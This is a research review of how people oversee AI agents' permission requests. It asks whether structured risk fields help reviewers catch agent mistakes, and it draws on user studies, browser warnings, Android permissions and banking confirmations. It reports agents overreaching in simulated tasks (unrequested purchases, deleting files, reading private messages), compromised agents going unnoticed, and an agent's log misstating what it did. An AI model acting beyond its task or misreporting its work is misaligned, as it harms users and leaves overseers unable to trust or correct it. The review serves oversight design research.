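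As with the comparison of flagged sessions, Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a folder was wrecked, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands in the same sessions, or how often the classifier blocked such commands.

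Anthropic did not vary the format of the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether fields would have helped. Anthropic also doesn't describe what the explanation beside the dangerous command said. If it made the command sound harmless, some testers may have believed it, which would make the experiment partly a test of misleading prose. If it matched the command, testers could have noticed the danger in either the explanation or the command.

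Under either interpretation, a better entry can help only people who read it. Most of the 1,053 testers approved a command whose danger was visible in its text, so correct fields in the same place probably wouldn't have stopped many of them. A field might do more if its computed value triggered a more demanding step, such as Cloudscape's typed confirmation.

Research on deception by agents gives some support to that idea. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and fewer than one in ten noticed. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because the warnings made it look transparent. The researchers concluded that warnings work better when they interrupt the person's work and are easy to check. Their agents were under attack rather than honestly mistaken, but the user faces much the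 same difficulty in both cases.

Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that human oversight helped agents avoid manipulative web designs. Oversight also narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental effort.

### Rules set in advance

One response to inattentive reviewers is to let people decide once, before the work starts. Yan tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach. The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

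One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions. A third group first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never allow) for each of four plain-language categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

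The categories closely resemble the proposed fields, but people who had thought about them beforehand were less well protected. People who answered every request blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for people with automatic review and about 40% for people with their own rules. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the automatic-review group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all of the required actions.

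Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on those actions during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were then asked about (66.8%), compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every request. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

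The approval rates alone exaggerate the difference. People who felt strongly about a category could choose "never", which removed their refusals from the count of answered requests and left a more permissive set. But part of the gap remains when every overreach action is counted, including those the rules blocked or allowed automatically. By that count, 60.4% went through in the rules group and 40.3% in the group that approved each action. Yan can't say why. Setting a rule may have made people feel that the matter was under control, and participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

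*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a review of research on how people read agents' records, describes a comparison in which the method of overseeing agents that operate a computer affected how many problem actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. In Yan's study, by contrast, the rules reduced the number of overreach requests each person saw from seven to about 5.7, but people judged the remaining requests more leniently.

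The group sizes are a reason for some caution, because Yan assigned people at random at first, then recruited extra participants to enlarge only the rules group. The gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among the first 94 usable participants, but only 16 of them were in the rules group. "Overreach" is also broader than harm. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, and 30 of the 34 people who approved actions one by one allowed it, perhaps because they were glad of the help.

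Yan's experiment provides little evidence about layout because every group saw the same plain-language description, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Although the descriptions were accurate, 12 of the 34 people who approved each action let the agent read their private messages, which nobody had asked it to do. The request described what the agent would access but not whether that access was part of the task, and the four fields also omit this information. Participants had to remember the day's goals and compare the request with them.

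### A checklist that repeated the agent's mistakes

Only one of these teams put an agent's wrong statements into a structured display. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The agent shows its plan, its actions with commentary, and screenshots, which the researchers together call a trace.

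Three studies each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the existing display and missed small errors that changed the result. One participant asked for a pizza and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart when the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to compare annual passes with day tickets for an aquarium. Six times it could not find the price for a child and estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

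The second study tested three summaries of the trace. Participants recognised the fewest wrong answers, 39%, with a flowchart of the agent's steps. They often explained that they had accepted an answer because the process looked reasonable. They recognised the most, 65%, with a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks could account for some of the gap.

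For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted by the evidence. Clicking an item opened the supporting text or screenshot. The researchers prepared the entries by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green tick. In this report's terms, the ticks were declared values, and some were mistaken assessments.

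Each participant judged four finished answers with the ordinary display and four with the checklist. Two answers in each set were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the checklist. When they found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the checklist and 271 with the ordinary display, though the interval around that difference includes zero.

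The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary display and the same number with the checklist, so the checklist did not help them catch more of the agent's mistakes in this sample. The two extra correct judgments with the checklist came from right answers that people using the ordinary display had wrongly rejected.

The checklist made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The researchers suggest that the highly visible green ticks may have contributed, and one participant said of the display, "It just seems like it's 100% confident [with] the check mark."

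This study is the best available evidence for the worry that fields make a mistake look official, but the evidence is weak. The confidence result rests on 22 answers from 12 people. The effect is large (0.85 standard deviations), but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the calculation treats the two sets of answers as if they came from separate groups. The study found higher confidence but no increase in acceptance. Greater confidence might lead someone to stop looking sooner, but the researchers leave that for later work.

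Permission requests differ from this task in ways that could make the result better or worse. Participants had about five minutes per answer and free use of the web, and many redid the task, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Reviewers in the Ledger study took about half a minute, so they would rely more on what was on the screen. The checklist also came on top of a long and tiring record, whereas four fields that replaced a single sentence would give people much less to read.

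Confidence was also a poor guide to oversight in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which describes 36 people overseeing agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, while their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Asking reviewers whether they understood a request would therefore be a weak test of a disclosure form.

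### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment with human reviewers appears to vary both the format of a permission request (prose or fields) and the accuracy of the agent's assessment, though some come close. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people decided on agents' requests for personal data, some of them for the wrong data, but every request carried the same caution. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests interface aids meant to make people think before they accept an AI's work. It scores missed mistakes in faulty output separately from needless doubts about sound output, as a test of permission requests would have to, but its participants were reviewing AI help with writing.

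The missing experiment would have four versions of one harmful request. The accountant's folder can serve as the example, assuming that the accountant has no need for payroll records:

| Format | Agent is right about the risk | Agent is wrong about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "This shares 214 files, including payroll records. Downloaded copies can't be recalled." | "This shares one file of summary totals and can be undone." |
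| Fields | Blast radius: 214 files. Data touched: payroll records. Reversibility: copies can't be recalled. | Blast radius: one file. Data touched: summary totals. Reversibility: can be undone. |

The action is the same in all four cells, and the right answer is always to refuse. Each reviewer would see one version. Comparing the two formats would show whether fields help people act on the risk when the agent states it correctly, and whether they help people notice the mistake or hide it from them when the agent is wrong. The reviewers would also answer ordinary harmless requests, which would give the legitimate approval rate.

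The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. The invented figures in the previous section had reviewers approving 70% of misjudged requests with prose and 85% with fields. For a comparison of two proportions p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of people per format is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With proportions of 0.70 and 0.85, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118 people per format, each seeing one misjudged request.

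Detecting a difference between 50% and 25% approval of correctly described requests, the other pair of invented figures, would take only 55 people per format. The comparison on misjudged requests needs more people, so it sets the size of the study at 118 in each of the four cells, or 472 in total. If the true effect on misjudged requests were half as large, from 70% to 77.5%, that comparison would need about 537 people per format.

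A study would need fewer participants if it tested only for an interaction, meaning that the effect of fields depends on whether the agent is right. With the same invented figures, 39 people per cell would be enough, because the two effects go in opposite directions. But an interaction would also appear if fields helped a great deal when the agent was right and did nothing when it was wrong, so finding one wouldn't show that fields make mistakes harder to catch.

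An experiment needs fewer participants if each one sees several misjudged requests, but someone who has caught one false entry will read the next form differently. Several answers from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. If each person gave six answers that had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, 120 answers would carry about as much information as 60 independent ones.

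Anthropic's method of swapping a single prompt in a long session would avoid both problems and keep harmful requests rare. Dividing its 1,053 testers among the four versions would have given about 263 per version, easily enough to distinguish approval rates of 70% and 85%. But the testers already approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which left little room to detect a worse format. Detecting a rise from 86% to 93% would take about 298 people per format. A session with fewer prompts, or with work that the participants cared about, might leave more room for the approval rate to rise or fall.

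The prose and the table fields make identical claims, which isolates the effect of the layout. In real use, the claims would often differ, as in the accountant example. A second version of the experiment could let an agent write freely in each format and keep any errors it made. That would test the proposal as people would encounter it, but it wouldn't show whether the layout or the content caused the result.

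It also matters which entry an experiment falsifies. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students using a general-purpose agent wanted confirmation most for a task that was hard to undo and visible to outsiders. They were no more cautious about the task described as having the highest stakes than about the low-stakes ones. Because the two properties occurred together in that study, separating their effects would require an experiment that varies each one while holding the stakes constant. If reviewers mainly react to the reversibility and recipient fields, a false "can be undone" would do more damage than a false file count.

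Researchers could add a third format, a form with computed values. Including it in the comparison on misjudged requests would take about 118 more people if its effect were also about 15 points. Participants should be able to open the folder from the request, and the researchers should record whether they do, because a reviewer who refuses without looking inside may just be nervous rather than have caught the mistake.

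## Experiments on whether the form of an explanation changes trust

Researchers have varied the form of AI explanations in tasks other than permission requests, such as accepting suggestions on a smartwatch, tuning a machine and reviewing code. They have mostly measured how much people say they trust a system. This is easy to collect with a questionnaire, but it doesn't necessarily match how well people catch the system's mistakes.

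### The same explanation as fields, charts or prose

A smartwatch experiment comes closest to testing four fixed fields. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, showed 44 people short videos filmed by a head-mounted camera and asked them to imagine they were wearing it. After each video, an AI model suggested an action on a device, such as opening a playlist, and the participant accepted or dismissed the suggestion on a simulated watch. Each person saw ten suggestions without an explanation, ten with a prose explanation, and ten with four short entries for the goal, activity, object and location that the model had inferred. The four entries appeared automatically only when the system had low confidence in its suggestion. Otherwise, participants could press a button to see them.

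People decided about 2.7 seconds faster with the four entries always visible than with prose, and found the entries less effort to read. They also accepted more of the suggestions, by about seven percentage points, but rated their trust in the AI and their understanding of it about the same in both formats. They were slightly less satisfied with the entries as explanations, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and in interviews people asked for more detail.

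The entries may have led to more acceptances by helping people recognize good suggestions, or by making them more likely to accept poor ones. The system had low confidence in half of the suggestions, and three raters who judged a sample thought these much less likely to be right. Wang and colleagues' main results don't separate the two effects, because they combine the good and doubtful suggestions in one acceptance rate. In permission requests, the first effect would raise the approval rate for legitimate requests, and the second would raise it for unsafe ones.

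*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared explanations given as a bar chart, a list of rules or prose. The 213 participants adjusted an imaginary egg-cooking machine whose recommended settings were slightly off. They had five tries per egg and learned after each one whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. They cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. With explanations, the share of eggs cooked perfectly rose from 29% to 54%, and the average trust score from 58.6 to 61.2. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, understanding or trust.

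The study is too small to support the first half of its title. With 71 people per format, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.47 standard deviations, or nearly five points on the trust score. Adding an explanation raised the score by only 2.6 points, so the study could easily have missed an equally large effect of format. Everyone also cooked eggs without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

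The explanations in this study were also broadly correct, and the machine alerted people to their mistakes, whereas a reviewer who approves a folder share gets no warning or second try.

### Stated trust and actual decisions

In code review, stated trust and actual decisions favored different formats. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with Python experience to accept or reject nine proposed code changes. An AI model recommended a decision on each change, with one of three levels of explanation:

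| What the participant saw | Stated trust (out of 5) | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and written comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, plus detailed notes attached to the code | 3.99 | 77% |

Trust rose with each addition to the recommendation, but agreement with the AI was highest with the comments alone. Only two differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the full explanation more than the bare recommendation, and they agreed with the AI more often when it gave comments than when it gave none. The fall in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance.

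Gao and colleagues suggest that the fall, if real, happened because more detail gave people more to object to. All the responses that questioned the AI's reasoning came from the version with detailed notes. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but overruled its recommendation because it seemed to contradict that argument. Someone reviewing a mistaken permission request would need to overrule the AI in the same way. In this study, however, the AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so every disagreement counted against the participant. The researchers propose an experiment that would pair each level of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations.

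The study has two other weaknesses as evidence about format. A programming error paired some code changes with some formats more often than others. The amount of text also varied greatly, and the comments averaged 320 words per code change and the notes another 473, far more than four fields would contain.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate how much they trusted 40 AI answers to exam-style questions, of which 10 were correct and 30 were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation. Participants also reported the main reason for each rating. They cited the explanation for about 65% of ratings and their own knowledge for between a fifth and a quarter.

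| Main reason for the rating | Trust in correct answers (out of 7) | Trust in wrong answers (out of 7) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | 0.06 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | 1.29 |

The two kinds of rating are almost identical for wrong answers. Only the gap between ratings for right and wrong answers shows that people who drew on their own knowledge could tell the two apart much better than people who relied on the explanation. A single average would mislead even more, because the people who were better at this also reported more trust overall.

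Question difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than correct ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. This fits the earlier suggestion that a folder's owner might catch errors that a new assistant would approve.

These results overstate how often people meet persuasive errors, since three-quarters of the answers were wrong and the researchers had removed the least convincing explanations. Although each person gave 40 ratings, Fan and colleagues treated the ratings as independent in most of their analyses, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Participants only rated their trust and never had to accept or refuse anything.

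Stated trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people catch errors. A study that reports one average for each format doesn't show whether people trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones. Even separate averages for right and wrong answers don't show what people would do, because someone who rates an answer 4.5 out of 7 might still click "allow". In the smartwatch study, the format changed acceptance without changing trust. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist study, people did not accept more wrong answers, but they became more confident in the ones they accepted.

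### Does a scientific look persuade by itself?

People have long worried that a claim can gain credibility from looking scientific, and an agent's mistake might gain it from looking like an official form. *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (The Jury Expert, 2015), by Aner Tal, describes the best-known experiments on charts, which he ran with Brian Wansink. In the first, 61 people read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of colds from 87% to 47%. Half also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of the others.

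In the second experiment, with 56 students, a chart raised the drug's average rating from 4.66 to 5.75 on a nine-point scale. The effect was stronger among students who expressed more belief in science. In the third, 57 shoppers read about an anti-inflammatory drug. Those who also saw its chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, while the others expected about four. Tal concluded that even trivial scientific-looking elements make information more convincing.

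In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen considered a simpler explanation, that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out. They later asked the students by what percentage the drug reduced illness, and the two groups did about equally well. But that question tests memory for a number in the text. The sample was also so small that the chart could have changed the share of correct answers by anywhere from −17 to +30 percentage points.

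Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the chart experiments four times, with 623 people in total, and added a better test of understanding, in which participants imagined 20 people who would all have caught a cold without the drug and estimated how many would still catch one with it. In the first experiment, the drug cut the risk from 87% to 47%, so the correct answer was 47/87 of the 20 people, or about 11.

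| Replication | People | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Size of errors with the chart, relative to text alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 123 | No clear effect | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| Second | 164 | No clear effect | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| Third | 176 | No clear effect | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Fourth | 160 | Lower belief | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

A value below 1 means people who saw the chart made smaller errors. From all four replications together, Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart probably improved understanding a little and very likely made people believe in the drug slightly less.

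The replicators couldn't explain why their results differed from the originals. The results differed most among people who saw only text, who rated the drug 4.7 out of 9 in the original second experiment but 6.5 in the replication. The original effect may therefore be due largely to a small group of unusually skeptical readers.

FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an index of replications, lists Dragicevic and Jansen's paper as the only replication of Tal and Wansink's work and records it as failed. The paper did not retest the chemical formula, so the evidence for that result still comes from 57 shoppers. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, a team led by Robert Michael also found no sign of an effect when it first reran a well-known study of the persuasive power of brain images, using 197 people.

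Some narrower claims may still hold. Tal cites a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant phrases about brain scans made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying only when the explanations were poor. Those phrases seemed to add evidence, whereas a bar chart only repeated numbers that readers already had.

Readers' existing views may also matter. Tal mentions research suggesting that neuroscience persuades mainly people who want to believe the argument. In Dragicevic and Jansen's fourth replication, the chart was less persuasive to people who doubted that a company could make such a drug. Someone reviewing an agent's request usually wants the task finished, so they may be easy to convince however the request is presented.

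The charts in these experiments accurately showed the numbers in the text, so even a successful replication would not have established whether people believe a false number from an agent more readily in a chart or a form than in text.

### Statistics, badges and confidence scores on wrong answers

Fan and colleagues come closer to that question because they varied both the layout and evidence of their explanations, mostly for wrong answers. Some explanations were plain text, while others used visual emphasis such as highlights, tables or figures. People trusted the two layouts about equally in most subjects, but trusted visual emphasis more in mathematics and logic.

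The type of evidence had a more consistent effect. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations that cited sources or statistics more than ones that appealed only to what the model had learned. Fan and colleagues also ranked 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout by how much more people trusted wrong answers presented that way than correct answers. Equations appeared in five of the top ten and all of the bottom ten. The ranking is noisy because each combination averaged only about 49 ratings of wrong answers, but it gives little support to the idea that a formal appearance reliably increases trust.

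In the accountant example, "One file" is closer to a statistic than to a layout. If Fan and colleagues' results carry over to permission requests, the number may persuade the owner more than the box around it does. The agent could write the same number in prose, but a blast radius field makes it give one every time. Fan and colleagues suggest that software should check each number and citation in an explanation and mark it as verified or unverifiable. That would let a reviewer tell a computed value from a declared one, but they haven't tested it.

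None of these experiments put a risk score or severity badge on a wrong answer. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist come closest. Fan and colleagues included some explanations that expressed doubt, for example by giving only 65% confidence in a recommendation, but they report no separate effect for these in their main results.

Wang and colleagues did calculate confidence scores, though they used them to decide when to display an explanation and did not show them to participants. They compared two kinds of score with human ratings of how likely 27 suggestions were to be right. The confidence that the model stated was barely related to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.17 that could easily be due to chance. A score that also took account of the model's consistency had a correlation of 0.56. To calculate it, the software asked the model for the same suggestion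 five more times and computed:

c = (1/5) × Σ sᵢ × (c₀ + cᵢ)/2

Here c₀ is the confidence the model stated in its first answer, cᵢ is its stated confidence in repeat i, and sᵢ is how closely that repeat matched the first answer, with 1 for a perfect match. If the model states a confidence of 0.8 every time but sᵢ is only 0.5 for each repeat, the score falls to 0.4.

A severity or confidence badge that an agent wrote itself could therefore be almost uninformative. A badge calculated from the consistency of the agent's answers would have a different weakness, because an agent can repeat the same mistake. In the accountant example, the agent would probably have given the same wrong answer if the software had asked it five more times, so its consistency score would have been high.

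The worry that fields make an agent's mistake look official has not been tested for permission requests. The evidence on charts counts against the broad claim that a formal look is persuasive by itself, but one study of trust ratings suggests that statistics and citations can make wrong answers more credible. To separate the effect of the form from the effect of a false number, an experiment would need three versions of the accountant request, all with the same mistake: prose that gives no number of files, prose that says "one file", and a field that contains "One file". If people approved the last two equally often but the first less often, the danger would come from the false number and not from the form.

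## Evidence from security warnings and permission dialogs

Browsers and phones interrupted people with security prompts long before agents did, and browser makers have recorded millions of responses. These records show what people did, whereas many of the experiments on explanations measured only how much people said they trusted a system.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted responses to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings shown to users who had agreed to share usage statistics. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that users overrode to continue to the site.

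| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing page, a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm that the connection is secure (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had been less encouraging. In one from 2009, between 55% and 100% of participants overrode SSL warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated it, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Similar reasons may explain why 86% of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. But ordinary Chrome users overrode 70% of SSL warnings on their own computers, so high override rates also occur outside the laboratory.

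People's responses to a warning seem to depend partly on how often that kind of warning is right. Malware and phishing warnings come from a list with very few errors, while many SSL warnings come from harmless faults in a site's setup. Nearly all permission requests from AI agents are harmless too, so reviewers have the same reason to expect a false alarm.

Part of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates arises because Firefox, by default, remembered a faulty site that the user had accepted, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. That behaviour would give a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Allow-rules distort agents' approval rates in the same way.

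Chrome's SSL warning stated what was wrong with the certificate a site used to prove its identity. The most common problem, an untrusted issuer, caused 56.0% of the warnings, and users overrode 81.8% of those. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users overrode 57.4% of those. Users clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds and about half of the expired-certificate warnings within 2.7 seconds.

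Akhawe and Felt interpret this pattern as fatigue with the most common message. They also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked before. If so, the pattern supports the idea that an unusual entry in a familiar form stands out. The data come from ordinary use, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Hardly anyone opened the extra information. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and no one in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". This is a problem for designs that put the evidence behind a link, as Hossain and colleagues' approval screen does. A reviewer who never opens the folder listing gets no protection from it, so a computed count should appear in the request itself.

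### Clearer words and a different design

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote and redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to help people understand the danger or, failing that, persuade them to turn back. The old text described a server whose certificate came from an entity the operating system did not trust. The new text, headed "Your connection is not private", warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

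The researchers first tested the wording in 7,537 one-question surveys. One question asked what might happen if respondents ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose a hacker reading their email over malware infecting their computer, compared with 37.7% with the old text. Guessing between the two answers would have been right about half the time.

The new text was no better than the old one at conveying which data was at risk. A warning about a bank's website concerns the data held there, such as bank statements. Only 18% of respondents chose that answer with either text, and 65% of those who saw the new text thought a hacker could see everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. A vague data field such as "personal data" might cause similar overestimates in permission requests, which is a reason to prefer entries like "12 payroll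 records".

Users of pre-release Chrome then saw different versions of the warning in a month-long field experiment in 2014. The new design had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

| Text | Design | Warnings after which users stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
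| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The clearer text alone barely changed behaviour, but the new design raised the share of warnings that people heeded by 26 percentage points. Felt and colleagues did not test the old text with the new design, so the clearer text may have mattered more once the design had slowed people down. After Chrome released the gray version to everyone, the share of warnings heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

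These figures show that more people turned back, but not whether they made better decisions, because the researchers could not tell real attacks from false alarms. In permission requests, the same approach could lead reviewers to refuse many harmless requests. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a design favouring refusal adds 26 points to the refusal rate for every kind of request, reviewers would stop about three more harmful requests and refuse nearly 260 more harmless ones. The software could limit these unnecessary refusals by making "refuse" the prominent button only when a computed value, such as the presence of payroll records, gives a reason to.

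### Android's list of permissions

Android used to show a fixed list of risks before a person installed an app. The list grouped the parts of the phone that the app could use by category, and tapping an entry showed more detail. People could accept everything or cancel. The app's developer declared the permissions, but the phone enforced them, so an app that hadn't declared permission to send text messages couldn't send any. The entries were therefore more trustworthy than those from the accountant's agent, although they described what an app could do, not what it would do.

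Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. The survey figure is what respondents reported and the laboratory figure is what researchers observed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), who worked on the study. The match suggests that respondents didn't greatly exaggerate their attention, though 25 people are too few to be sure. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed.

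Survey respondents also understood permissions poorly, and only 3% correctly answered questions about all three permissions they were given. The test was strict, since it expected people to know, for example, that permission to read a calendar doesn't include permission to change it. But a short, standard label can mislead even the people who study it. The researchers designed the camera question on the assumption that the permission didn't cover stored photos, then discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission.

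The study uses a standard model in which a person must notice, understand, believe and care about a warning, in that order, before it can change their behaviour. Fixed fields mainly help with understanding, but most Android users did not notice the permission list. It also appeared after they had pressed "Download", when they had presumably made up their minds. An agent's request is harder to overlook because it halts the work, but a reviewer can still answer without reading the fields.

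The list did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when they cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this informed minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews of intrusive apps. People reviewing an agent's request have no such help, because nobody else has seen that specific request, such as one to share a particular folder with a particular accountant.

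### Correct fields in a bank transfer

Android users had little to compare the permission list with, whereas bank customers know which account they want to pay. Some banks confirm a transfer by texting the customer the amount, the destination account number and a one-time code. If malicious software on the computer has changed the destination account, the message shows the changed number. A customer who compares it with the intended number can notice the fraud and stop the transfer by not entering the code.

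*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people notice that the account number in a transaction has been changed, and *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports the results. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when half the digits had been changed and 61% of the time when only one digit in eight had. The field showed the actual destination account in every case, so the attacks succeeded because people did not compare it with the account they intended, or did not compare it closely enough.

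The size of the discrepancy probably matters for agents too. If the owner of the accounts folder had asked for one summary, they would notice "214 files" more easily than one wrong letter in a recipient's address. But the experiment provides no evidence about false entries.

In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the same confirmation method they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and showed the fraudulent details on the computer's confirmation page. Many participants checked the transfer against that page instead of the original invoice, so the details matched. A majority did not check at all. People with a technical background were less likely to fall for the attack.

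An agent's permission request could lead users to make the same error. If the agent has written "I'll share the summary with your accountant" in the conversation and then "Summary totals" in the data field, the two statements agree because the agent wrote both. Showing the user's original instruction beside the fields could provide an independent check, as the invoice did.

Alzomai and colleagues concluded that software should compare the account numbers. They proposed that a customer photograph the computer screen with a phone, which would read the account number from the picture and check it against the bank's message. In a trial with 12 people, the phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 photographs. An agent's software could compare an address with the user's saved contacts without a camera. This comparison can find discrepancies between records, but it cannot show that the user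 chose the right accountant.

Another solution is to have people supply the critical value themselves. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen, 2016) studied a scheme in which customers enter the important details of a transfer instead of checking details shown to them. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, recommends something similar for websites in *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*. A file picker, for instance, gives a site only the file the user selects, and selecting it is already part of the task.

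In the accountant example, the agent could have asked the owner to choose the document to send. The owner would probably have picked the summary, and the agent's belief about the folder wouldn't have mattered. This works for choices that people can easily make, but having the user make every choice would defeat the purpose of an agent.

### Drawing attention to the decisive field

When people do have to check a value, a designer can make it harder to skip. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo et al., 2013) tested this on software installation dialogs. Some designs only highlighted the most important field, while others also briefly withheld the risky option to draw attention to that field. In two experiments, people who saw the designs with the delay were less likely to ignore signs that the software might be harmful.

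The third experiment resembles a long run of routine permission requests. Participants answered the same dialog many times while its highlighted field contained nothing useful, and then critical information appeared in that field. People whose dialog had temporarily stopped them from proceeding were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog.

Delays and extra clicks don't always work, however. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users overrode theirs more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two of the three clicks needed to override an SSL warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click through the rest. In their paper on SSL warnings, Felt and colleagues put the benefit of extra steps at 2% to 15%, depending on how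 complex each step is.

An extra step might therefore do more if it requires the reviewer to use the information in the field. Having to type "214" before sharing the folder would make the owner read the file count, while having to type "confirm" would not. This helps only if the count is right. If the field contained the agent's incorrect "One file", typing "1" would make the owner repeat the mistake and perhaps feel surer of it. No one appears to have tested what happens when reviewers are made to read a false entry.

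### The reasons that apps give

Apps and websites can add a short free-text reason when they request access to something like a phone's camera or location. *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025), a dissertation at Saarland University, brings together three studies of these reasons on phones and websites. The first found that whether a request included a reason influenced people's decisions, and the second found that particular phrasings did too.

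Neither finding shows that good reasons work better than bad ones. A reason can be well phrased and false, and the person answering the request often can't check it. Elbitar raises the question of standardising reasons to prevent manipulation. Fixed wording could remove persuasive phrasing, which would also help when an agent is honestly mistaken but writes well. However, a plainly worded claim such as "Can be undone" could still be false.

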